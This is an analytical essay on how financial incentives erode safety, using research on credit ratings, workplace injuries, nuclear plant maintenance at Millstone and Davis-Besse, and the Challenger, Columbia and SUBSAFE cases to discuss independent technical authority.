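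Moody's had always needed revenue, but once the listing gave it its own share price, its managers' pay could follow its results more closely. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards can backfire when a person has two tasks and only one is easy to measure. Moody's reports revenue every quarter, but a careless rating may not matter until a borrower defaults years later. One former managing director told investigators that the culture had changed from that of an academic department to "one which values revenues at all costs".

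The study's main weakness is that it covers one listing at one company. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that something else that affected Moody's more than S&P around 2000 could have contributed to the result.

### Earnings targets, debt and injuries at work

Researchers can use injury records to run a test across many more companies. Analysts publish forecasts of each company's earnings, and investors can sell heavily after even a small miss. When eBay fell one cent short of the forecast for the last quarter of 2004, its shares dropped 22%. A manager who expects to fall just short can try to close the gap by making people work faster or by postponing training.

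*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) matched American injury records for 2002 to 2011 with the finances of 868 companies. About one worker in 24 was injured or fell ill in a year when the company met or just beat earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies. Rates were lower both at companies that missed forecasts and at those that beat them comfortably, so financial weakness alone does not explain the pattern. Injuries were more common where workloads had increased and where managers had cut spending they could easily postpone.

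Caskey and Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's compensation costs more, and at companies with many government contracts. Each condition gives managers a more immediate reason to care about injuries. The study cannot prove that earnings targets caused the harm, because companies that only just meet a forecast may differ in other ways.

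Debt can have a similar effect, because interest payments use up cash that could pay for safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) followed American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies), its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

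Badly run companies might have both more debt and more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons outside their control: a temporary tax break in 2004, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, most clearly in companies with a lot of debt. These were not randomised experiments, but a single hidden cause would have to explain the same pattern in three unrelated events. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces also became less safe when companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs.

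### Why injuries fell after buyouts

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after private-equity buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. The evidence above would suggest the opposite, since a private-equity firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell it later at a profit.

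The study compared workplaces of the acquired companies with similar ones in the same industry, from four years before each buyout to four years after. The annual number of injuries per 100 workers fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the comparison group, or 11.1% to 15.0% of the average before the buyouts. Surprise government inspections also found fewer violations, so companies were not just hiding injuries. Job cuts were larger at the safer sites, so the new owners had not simply closed the dangerous ones.

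Debt still seemed to do harm, because injuries fell less after buyouts that used more of it. Something else must have outweighed that harm, plausibly the escape from short-term market pressure. Injuries fell more at companies that had shown signs of such pressure, such as coverage by many analysts and frequent trading by shareholders. A smaller sample of companies that were already private showed no change after a buyout. One former private-equity executive told the researchers that his firm sometimes expected earnings to fall for the first two years while it invested, and that managers of a listed company "don't have that luxury". Executives also described closer monitoring of daily operations, which could have prevented accidents even without a change in market pressure.

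Market attention may also benefit safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts' forecasts can tempt managers to cut corners, but analysts can also ask about accidents. The buyout researchers call their own conclusions about short-term pressure speculative.

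The results are easier to reconcile when we consider who pays for the harm. Injuries to workers cost a company money through lost time, fines and higher insurance premiums, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more injuries had lower market values. An owner who cares only about money but can wait several years therefore has good reason to prevent injuries. The same owner has much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders who will never make the company pay for it. Buyouts may thus protect a company's own workers without remedying amoral drift, which concerns harm to everyone else.

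A company with enough money for safety can still be under pressure to save time. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, a study of American metal mines, found that injuries rose substantially when metal prices went up, even though the mines had more money for safety. The higher prices had made each hour of lost production more expensive. When mines received extra cash without a higher price for their current output, injuries fell. Anthropic, which raised about $81 billion in its listing, is more like a mine in a boom than a company struggling with debt. It can afford to test its models thoroughly, but each week of testing delays the sale of a very valuable product.

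## Cost targets and managers' pay in nuclear power

Owners of nuclear plants also forgo a large profit on every day a reactor stands idle, because reactors cost a great deal to build and comparatively little to run. They can check output and spending each month, but find it much harder to judge the condition of thousands of pipes, valves and welds. A manager under pressure to meet the monthly figures can therefore fall behind on maintenance for years before the owner notices.

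### A manager with two tasks

The theory that helps to explain the rise in Moody's ratings fits a power plant even better, because one of its original examples is a worker who must both produce output and care for the machines. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a simple rule for pay:

*w* = *αx* + *β*

The manager's wage *w* is a fixed salary *β* plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of measured performance *x*. If there are several measures, each can have its own bonus. But if a manager is responsible for both output and maintenance and the owner can measure only output, the owner cannot offer a bonus for maintenance.

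Holmström and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Suppose a plant manager on a plain salary gives 20 hours a week to output and 20 to maintenance. For each hour she adds to output, she gives up half an hour of maintenance. With one plausible assumption about how much she minds long hours, the model gives these results:

| Bonus for each hour's worth of output | Hours on output | Hours on maintenance |
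|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| $50 | 28 | 16 |
| $100 | 36 | 12 |

With the larger bonus, the owner sees output rise and the manager work 48 hours a week instead of 40. The owner cannot tell from the monthly figures that the manager has cut maintenance by 40%.

An owner who understood this would offer a smaller bonus. If measured output reflects her effort exactly, the best bonus is

*α* = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

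where *B*₁ is the value to the owner of an extra hour on output, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on maintenance, and *k* is the maintenance time she gives up for each extra hour on output. If both kinds of hour are worth $100 and *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is $50. If an hour of maintenance is worth $200, the best bonus is zero. When luck also affects measured output and the manager dislikes risk, any positive bonus should be smaller still.

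If an hour spent on output tires an employee exactly as much as an hour spent on maintenance, even a tiny bonus for output makes her abandon maintenance. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer who needs both tasks done should in that case pay a fixed salary and no bonus. A contractor who owns the equipment can safely be given stronger incentives, because she bears the loss if it deteriorates. The employer can also split the job, paying one person a bonus for output and another a salary for maintenance.

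The formula includes only the value of maintenance to the owner. An owner who would pay for only part of the damage from an accident will set *B*₂ too low and choose a bonus that is higher than is good for the people who live nearby.

### Northeast Utilities and Millstone

In the mid-1980s, Northeast Utilities, which generated and distributed electricity in southern New England, set out to become the region's cheapest supplier. It expected the government to open electricity markets to competition, and management consultants were recommending low-cost strategies to many companies. Its nuclear plants were expensive, so managers had to hold down spending on them to reach the goal. *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* (MacAvoy and Rosenthal, 2001) describes how the company kept to this strategy for about a decade despite extreme resistance from employees, regulators and the public.

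MacAvoy and Rosenthal recount in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* that the company's managers met many of their cost goals, and that earnings, the share price and executives' pay all improved. Over the same years, the reactors had increasingly severe failures, and the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, took more and more action against the company. Richard Bower, an emeritus professor of finance at Dartmouth College, points out in a comment on the book that executives' short-term incentives depended on income. Cutting the maintenance budget raised income at once, while a shutdown might be years away.

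The board could have stopped management's strategy, but MacAvoy and Rosenthal found that directors did not constrain it, even though shareholders stood to lose most of their investment if the NRC closed the plants. Ira Millstein, a corporate lawyer who also commented on the book, thought it showed directors ignoring explicit warnings while a complacent management reassured them.

In January 1996 the NRC put all three reactors at Millstone, the company's plant in Connecticut, on its watch list. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the company shut Unit 2 in February because of a problem with screens in the containment sump, where pumps draw cooling water after a leak. It shut Unit 3 in March because of a problem with a valve that helps seal the containment building. By July the company needed the NRC's permission to restart any of them.

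Recovery was slow and expensive. At each of the two newer reactors, 300 people spent two years bringing the reactor into line with its design records, and this work alone cost more than $500 million in total. The company decided Unit 1 was uneconomic and never reopened it. It later broke up its generating business and auctioned the pieces.

MacAvoy and Rosenthal conclude that accepting such a risk was in managers' own interest, particularly between 1992 and 1996. In an invented example, spending cuts save $60 million a year but create a 10% annual chance of a shutdown that costs $1 billion. The owners lose an average of $40 million a year. An executive who receives 1% of the savings gains $600,000 a year and has a 59% chance of leaving after five years with $3 million and no shutdown. If there is a shutdown, she may lose her job, but she does not have to cover the $1 billion loss.

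Hart and Zingales's term "amoral drift" describes companies that serve their shareholders at other people's expense. Northeast Utilities' managers put the public at risk but then cost the shareholders a fortune too, so even an investor who cared only about money would have had good reason to stop them.

### Was cost cutting really the cause?

Bruce Kenyon, whom Northeast Utilities recruited in late 1996 to run its nuclear business, rejected the usual explanation that cost cutting had caused Millstone's decline. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the plant's resources "were not out of line with the rest of industry". He blamed ineffective leadership and inefficient procedures, which left jobs unfinished and both managers and staff frustrated. Marty Bowling, who led the recovery of Unit 2 on loan from another utility, also called poor leadership the root cause.

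Kenyon knew the plant and had little reason to protect his predecessors, so his view deserves weight. But the rest of the industry was a weak benchmark. Other companies were holding down their costs too, so a company could restrict spending on its plants severely and still spend roughly what its peers did. Hewlett (1996), in *Economic and Regulatory Factors Affecting the Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plants*, found that operating and maintenance costs at American nuclear plants rose by about 11% a year, after inflation, from 1975 to 1987, and by about 1% a year after that. Hewlett attributed the slowdown to changes in economic incentives and found little evidence that regulation had caused it.

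The two-task model also suggests that spending is the wrong thing to measure. The manager in the example neglects maintenance by giving it less of her time, which she could do without cutting its budget. Kenyon found equipment in poor condition, low expectations and a badly damaged relationship between employees and their leaders. Executives who cared mainly about cost targets could have caused all of these problems on an average budget.

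Incompetent executives could have produced the same result, whatever their pay. MacAvoy and Rosenthal studied only one company, so they cannot show what the same people would have done under a different pay scheme. Kenyon's objection does rule out the simplest explanation, that Millstone ran out of money. It leaves open why leaders tolerated poor maintenance for so long. MacAvoy and Rosenthal have the better explanation for that, which is that tolerating it was financially rewarding for several years.

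### Davis-Besse and the postponed inspection

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's head, the six-inch-thick steel cap that closes the top of the reactor vessel. The water inside the vessel contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. Water had leaked through cracked tubes, and the acid had eaten through the head down to a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, had begun to bulge and crack.

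A burst lining would have caused the reactor to lose cooling water, and its core would probably have melted if the backup systems had then failed. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had recently argued for more time before it had to inspect for cracks. Operators of other plants had found cracks in the same kind of tube, known as a nozzle. The worst ran around a nozzle's circumference, and if one went all the way round, pressure could eject the nozzle from the head. In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31, which they could do only with the reactor shut down. By November 1, the operators of ten of the 12 reactors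 in the two highest-risk groups had complied or agreed to comply. The two exceptions were Davis-Besse and a reactor that soon received a 19-day extension from the NRC because it had already been shut for part of the year.

FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. The company told senior NRC officials what an extra shutdown would cost, especially since it would have to shut down again for refuelling a few months later. It also warned that the extra shutdown could affect winter electricity supplies, that specialist inspectors and equipment were in short supply, and that the inspectors would be exposed to more radiation. These details come from *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the NRC's inspector general.

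FirstEnergy offered photographs of the head from earlier shutdowns as evidence that the reactor was safe. NRC staff found the photographs too poor in quality to justify an exception. The staff also knew that operators had inspected the six other reactors of the same make and found cracks in every one. On November 16 the head of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order to shut Davis-Besse down. The covering memorandum called it "unacceptable" to run the plant beyond December 31 without an inspection.

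The NRC never issued the order. It agreed to let the reactor run until February 16, 2002, about six weeks past the deadline. Inspectors then found cracks in five of the 69 nozzles, according to ENR, a construction industry magazine, and workers discovered the hole soon afterwards. The reactor did not restart until March 2004.

### What investigators found about the NRC

The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the delay. He also found that senior officials had "strong justification" to order the plant shut, as CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reported. The NRC's commissioners rejected most of these findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003), the agency's chairman, replied that one of the report's five findings was partly correct and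 the other four were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". George Mulley, one of the investigators, stood by the report but told ENR that people were reading too much into it. He said his office had not concluded that NRC staff gave money too much weight or sacrificed public safety.

The NRC's main defence was that its staff had been deciding about cracks. In *Regulating the NRC* (2002), a report by the Ohio public broadcaster Ideastream, Brian Sheron says they did not know about the hole and would have closed the plant immediately if they had. Sheron, a senior manager in the NRC's reactor office, was involved in the decision, but it would still be unfair to judge it by a danger that nobody at the NRC had recognised.

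GAO's criticism does not depend on hindsight, however. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so staff borrowed guidance for changes to a plant's licence, did not always follow it and took more than a year to write down their reasons. They first judged that the plant failed several safety tests, and GAO could not establish how they later concluded that it passed. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low and ignored uncertainty. Even that estimate was higher than the NRC generally accepts. The records were too thin for GAO to judge whether the decision itself was unreasonable, but it concluded that the decision process "lacks credibility". The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance.

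NRC inspectors had also missed earlier warnings. They had seen boric acid on the reactor head and clogging the air monitors, but did not understand what it could mean and did not fully report it. Because the NRC rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" during the years when GAO thinks the corrosion was spreading, it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Bell (2004), the inspector general, records in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that a senior NRC official had acknowledged an institutional failure in the agency's oversight of the plant's April 2000 refuelling.

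FirstEnergy later commissioned a study for an arbitration with its insurer. The study, which the NRC learned of in 2007, concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. FirstEnergy's earlier analysis had found that the damage developed over a much longer period, and the company had a financial stake in the new conclusion. If the later study is right, inspectors had less chance of spotting the hole in 2000, but the extra six weeks in operation were more dangerous.

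FirstEnergy's request meets the test for erosion because a later inspection meant less protection, the latest evidence from similar reactors suggested more danger, and the delay let the company avoid a separate shutdown. The NRC's part is harder to judge. Its staff had chosen the December deadline to give operators five months to arrange an inspection, not on the basis of any scientific analysis, and Meserve could reasonably call six more weeks a slight delay. But the staff had concluded in November that they could not be sure of protecting the public after the deadline, and the NRC never clearly documented what had changed.

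### Reactors sold into competitive markets

If the desire for profit generally erodes safety at nuclear plants, the sales of American reactors that began in the late 1990s should have reduced it. About half of the country's commercial reactors passed from utilities with government-regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Regulated utilities could often pass higher costs on to their customers, while independent companies kept any savings and absorbed any waste. Some policymakers therefore feared that the new owners would spend too little on safety.

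Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this fear by comparing how safety changed at reactors that were sold and at those that stayed with regulated utilities. The change at the second group shows what would probably have happened at the sold reactors without a sale. For example, if yearly malfunctions fell by four at sold reactors and by three at the others, a fall of only one would be attributed to the sale. Hausman also allowed for differences in the reactors' technology and size.

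No reactor in the country had a catastrophic accident in this period, so Hausman used more common events. She counted fires, malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, and the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and she looked at workers' exposure to radiation. All four measures fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Hausman cautions that the size of each effect is uncertain because such events are rare.

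The sold reactors achieved this while running more. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed the increase with more years of data.

The improvement in safety has proved less robust. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined Hausman's results for unplanned shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect of a sale became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman disputed their criticisms in a *Comment* (2019). Even if Lei and Tsai are right, they found that safety failed to improve, not that it declined, so the fear that independent companies would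 generally run their reactors less safely still lacks support.

### How profit can both protect and endanger a reactor

Hausman thinks the new owners took better care of their reactors because breakdowns had become so costly. Suppose a reactor produces 900 megawatts and earns $20 on each megawatt-hour after running costs. Each idle day then costs its owner

900 × 24 × $20 = $432,000

and a two-year shutdown costs about $315 million, before any repairs. An owner facing such losses has good reason to replace a worn pump before it fails. Under the old rules, a utility that could recover its costs from customers had less to gain from doing so.

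The same calculation explains why an owner might put off an inspection. If looking for cracks keeps the reactor idle for 20 days, the inspection costs about $8.6 million in lost profit. If the owner can avoid this loss by waiting for the next refuelling, the delay is profitable unless it raises the chance of a two-year shutdown by more than 20/730, or 2.7 percentage points. Many owners would judge the added risk to be lower than that, and would usually be right. FirstEnergy asked for a three-month delay, but it misjudged the risk and lost two years of production.

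The cost of idle time can reduce the small, frequent faults in Hausman's data while encouraging owners to postpone the search for rare, serious ones. Her measures would be slow to reveal the second effect. A reactor head can corrode for a long time without causing a fire or an unplanned shutdown, and Davis-Besse had a good rating while its reactor head was corroding. Hausman acknowledges that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with the events she could count.

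Millstone also differs in that Northeast Utilities was still a regulated utility when it made its cuts, although it was preparing for competition. An owner's fear of a long shutdown protects a reactor only if the people who run it share that fear, and executives whose pay depended on the current year's income had little reason to. Holmström and Milgrom's contractor looks after her equipment because she owns it. A salaried executive with an annual bonus is also strongly rewarded for output but has no such stake in the equipment.

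The threat of a shutdown also has to be credible, which depends on the regulator. In *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, Rust and Rothwell (1995) studied how operators behaved before and after Three Mile Island, when the NRC became much readier to close unsafe reactors. They inferred from monthly operating records that utilities came to see imprudent operation as far more costly. The average plant had 7.4 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and 1.6 in 1990, though better technology and experience explain some of that fall. They also point out that the law limits what operators must pay after an accident, so without regulation operators would give safety too little weight.

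Evidence from other countries also suggests that competition is not enough by itself. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) found that the effect of opening electricity markets on reactors' reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest gains in the United States and Canada. Hausman warns that her result might not hold if the NRC became less strict, or at a plant about to close. An owner with only a year of production left has little future profit to protect, and may decide that a repair is no longer worth paying for.

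## Long runs without accidents, and safety engineers who can stop work

In any hazardous industry, managers and regulators are tempted to relax when the safety record is good, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. But if the accident they fear is rare, years without one are weak evidence that they have prevented it.

### What ten safe years prove

Suppose a plant's risk of a major accident is either 1% a year or 0.1% a year, and nobody knows which. The chance of ten years without an accident is

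0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% at the higher risk

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% at the lower risk

A clean record is likely in both cases, so it does little to tell them apart. An observer who began at even odds should now put the chance that the plant is the riskier kind at

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.990) ≈ 48%

She would need to see about 243 safe years before she could lower that figure to 10%.

A manager who drops a precaution and raises the yearly risk of an accident from 0.1% to 1% will probably still go ten years without one, and can then cite those years as new evidence that the precaution was unnecessary.

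The space shuttle had a similar problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) quotes a 1989 estimate by a congressional research office that if each flight had a 98% chance of success, NASA had an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. Even at that level of risk, NASA had a 62% chance of completing the 24 successful flights that came before the first disaster.

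Near misses are more common than accidents, so an organisation can learn from them much faster. Shuttle engineers saw many, such as scorched seals and damaged heat tiles. What they learned depended on whether they took the damage as a warning or as proof that the shuttle could survive it.

### How work drifts towards danger

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how ordinary work can become dangerous without anyone choosing to take a risk. He pictured work as moving around a space with three boundaries, which mark where the organisation fails economically, where the workload becomes unacceptable, and where the work is no longer safe.

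Inside the space, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs. They try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. If someone crosses it and cannot get back, an accident may result.

Extra layers of protection can hide this movement. The ammonia plant might have a relief valve, a pressure alarm and an operator who watches the gauge. If the operator stops watching, nothing happens, because the alarm still works. If a technician then postpones the alarm's test, still nothing happens. Each shortcut is safe only while the other protections work, and the people taking shortcuts may not know about each other's.

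Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had made decisions at different times about the ship's load, passenger numbers, schedule and docking procedure. Each was trying to save money or time in one part of the operation, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. He concluded that if one trigger had not set off such an accident, another probably would have later.

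Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. People tend to use up a wider safety margin by working closer to the boundary, and a safety campaign helps only while someone keeps it going. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. That is hard to do for a rare hazard, because an organisation can go ten years without an accident whether or not it has crossed the boundary. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which supports the logic of his account but cannot show how often real organisations behave this way.

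### When damage becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the **normalisation of deviance** by studying NASA. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises it as a gradual process in which people come to define as normal what they once regarded as an anomaly. For example, a part shows damage its designers did not expect. Engineers analyse the damage, decide the part can tolerate it and approve another flight. When that flight returns safely, they have a precedent, and slightly worse damage next time seems close to what they have already accepted.

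Rasmussen described behaviour that moves towards a fixed limit, often because people cannot see it, whereas the people Vaughan described see a warning and revise their idea of where the limit is. Rasmussen's kind of drift can consist of hundreds of undocumented shortcuts, but NASA came to accept damage as normal through formal reviews, with data, discussion and signatures. Making the limit visible therefore does not help much if all the reviewers have already looked at the damage and agreed to accept it, and somebody outside the group has to be able to overrule them.

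### Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA had found O-rings damaged by hot gas on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any such damage.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a primary seal had failed on one flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row. The senior officials responsible for approving Challenger's flight did not know about the constraint or the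 waivers.

Engineers also had a warning about cold weather. After a January 1985 launch that followed three exceptionally cold nights, they found that hot gas had passed a primary O-ring and reached the secondary one. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but they thought such weather was unlikely to return, and the work had low priority.

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Allan McDonald, its representative there, wanted the response to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). Mulloy objected: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

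Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Their managers then reversed the recommendation, although engineers still opposed the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, described the company's general manager as pressing for the launch, according to the Online Ethics Center. Stanley Reinartz, a more senior manager at Marshall, told the commission he had decided not to pass the engineers' concerns to the next level of management.

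The commission concluded that NASA had made Thiokol prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that the launch was safe. The engineers had no tests showing how the O-rings would erode in such cold, so they could not prove that the joint would fail. If NASA had required proof of safety, the same lack of data would probably have kept Challenger on the ground.

NASA was a government agency, but it was under commercial pressure too. It launched satellites for private customers, and the commission said the country's dependence on the shuttle had created relentless pressure to fly more often. Thiokol was dealing with an impatient customer in NASA.

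### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank and hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas got into the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

NASA's original rules required the tank to shed no debris that could endanger the shuttle, whose heat tiles were so delicate that a light press of a thumbnail could mark them. Yet NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles after Columbia's first flight in 1981, and over the life of the programme shuttles came back with an average of 143 marks. Managers gradually came to see repairing the damage as routine maintenance between flights. In 1988, debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, but that spot happened to have a thick aluminium plate beneath it. Atlantis's commander later said that without the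 plate, heat might have burned through.

Foam from one ramp near the front of the shuttle's fuel tank was especially dangerous because it came off in large pieces. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece came off and damaged a booster. Managers had classed every earlier loss from this ramp that they knew about as an anomaly, which they had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time they only asked for a study, due after the next flight, and then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's.

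The review that approved the next flight included a slide stating that lost foam had not seriously damaged a shuttle in 112 flights. But according to the same slide, only three of those flights had lost foam from the ramp, so the evidence about large pieces came from just three flights. Even if each loss had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the shuttle, it would survive three losses 73% of the time. NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would keep its foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this calculation "sleight-of-hand" and found that foam had come off the ramp on about one flight in ten.

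The shuttle programme was short of money and time. Its budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and its workforce, including contractors, had fallen from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. NASA wanted to launch a major section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, to show the White House and Congress that it could keep a schedule. That required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found more evidence to support employees who said there was.

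During the flight, engineers asked for images of Columbia's wing. Managers refused, and told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without explaining how. The engineers therefore had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Their computer model had been designed for objects about 400 times smaller than the piece of foam that hit the wing. The board concluded that NASA had again reversed the burden of proof, and that its culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam.

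### Did managers know they were gambling?

The main objection to Vaughan's explanation is that managers knew about the danger and took the risk anyway. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, says the presidential commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette.

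The Columbia board replied that someone playing Russian roulette knows he may be about to die. NASA's staff had assessed each flight separately, and each decision had seemed reasonable to them at the time. The board's reply is not independent support for Vaughan, because she largely wrote the chapter in which it appears, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

Her explanation fits Columbia better than Challenger. The board found no series of documents showing growing alarm about foam, whereas booster engineers had written such documents about the O-rings. Normalisation can explain why NASA kept flying with damaged seals for years. It is a less convincing explanation for the decision to launch Challenger, because engineers who had accepted earlier damage said the night before that this flight was different. Mulloy may still have sincerely believed that the joint was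 safe. But he had heard a specific warning and knew that a delay would be costly, so it seems fair to say at least that he "should have known".

Penalties might deter managers who knowingly take risks, but they will have less effect on managers who honestly misjudge the danger, because people do not expect to be punished for a risk they do not see. An independent engineer with the power to refuse approval can help in both cases, and she does not have to work out what the managers believe.

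### How SUBSAFE works

The US Navy created such a system after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, with 129 people on board. Investigators think a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, though the cause is not certain. During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors had tested only as many of its about 3,000 similar joints as they could without delaying the ship. Of the 145 they tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 may have been.

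Two months later the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow aim of keeping water out of submarines and making sure they can surface if it gets in. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, described to Congress how it works:

1. The Navy defines which parts of the submarine are critical to those two goals and writes the safety requirements into its contracts.
2. Workers create a signed record of each critical job, including the materials, welds and tests. Without this evidence the Navy will not certify the work, however good it is.
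3. Reviewers who did not do the work check the records, and government supervisors monitor the contractor.
4. Auditors inspect a sample of the work and equipment on the submarine. They also make periodic checks of the organisations that do such work, including Navy headquarters.
5. The manager in charge of the submarine assembles the evidence. Technical experts and the SUBSAFE office must both approve it before a senior official authorises sea trials, and that official must first resolve any dissenting opinions.
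6. After the trials, the Navy carries out another review before it allows unrestricted operation.
7. Any later work on a critical part needs its own signed records, and crews and shipyards must keep up a schedule of inspections.

Three separate groups at headquarters share the responsibility. Programme managers look after cost and schedule, technical authorities set the requirements and are the only ones who can approve an exception, and the SUBSAFE office audits everyone's compliance. A programme manager who is running late therefore cannot waive a requirement the way Mulloy waived the launch constraint.

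From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. It lost only one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board and was not SUBSAFE-certified. Losses had been common enough before that luck alone is very unlikely to explain such a large drop over 40 years. But SUBSAFE may not be the only cause, because submarine technology also improved.

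Normalisation affected SUBSAFE too. In the mid-1980s, when the Navy had gone about 20 years without losing a certified submarine, its reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements. The Navy had already started to respond to audits and equipment failures, and in 1985 it had given the office that audits the programme more independence. Staff now receive annual training that includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Rasmussen thought a safety campaign needs this kind of continuous counter-pressure.

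### NASA's technical authority

A NASA team studied the SUBSAFE programme from July to December 2002, before the agency lost Columbia, according to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). NASA's own safety staff had much less power than SUBSAFE's. At the start of the Columbia inquiry, NASA officials claimed that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* found that this was not true in practice.

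The board recommended a technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by Warwick for the aviation news site FlightGlobal. The board did not expect the extra care that follows an accident to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

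NASA created an independent engineering function before it resumed flights in July 2005, but an outside panel judged that it had met the intent of only 12 of the board's 15 conditions for resuming them, according to BTW Media. On the first flight, the tank shed another large piece of foam. NASA stopped flying again and redesigned part of the tank, whereas it had kept flying after a foam loss in 2002.

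NASA later made technical authority part of its general management rules, so the arrangement outlasted the initial alarm. Its effectiveness is harder to judge. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident before it retired in 2011, but even with a 2% risk of one on every flight, it would have had a 64% chance of that record. It would be more useful to count how often the technical authority refused a waiver that a programme manager wanted, and how often the refusal stood.

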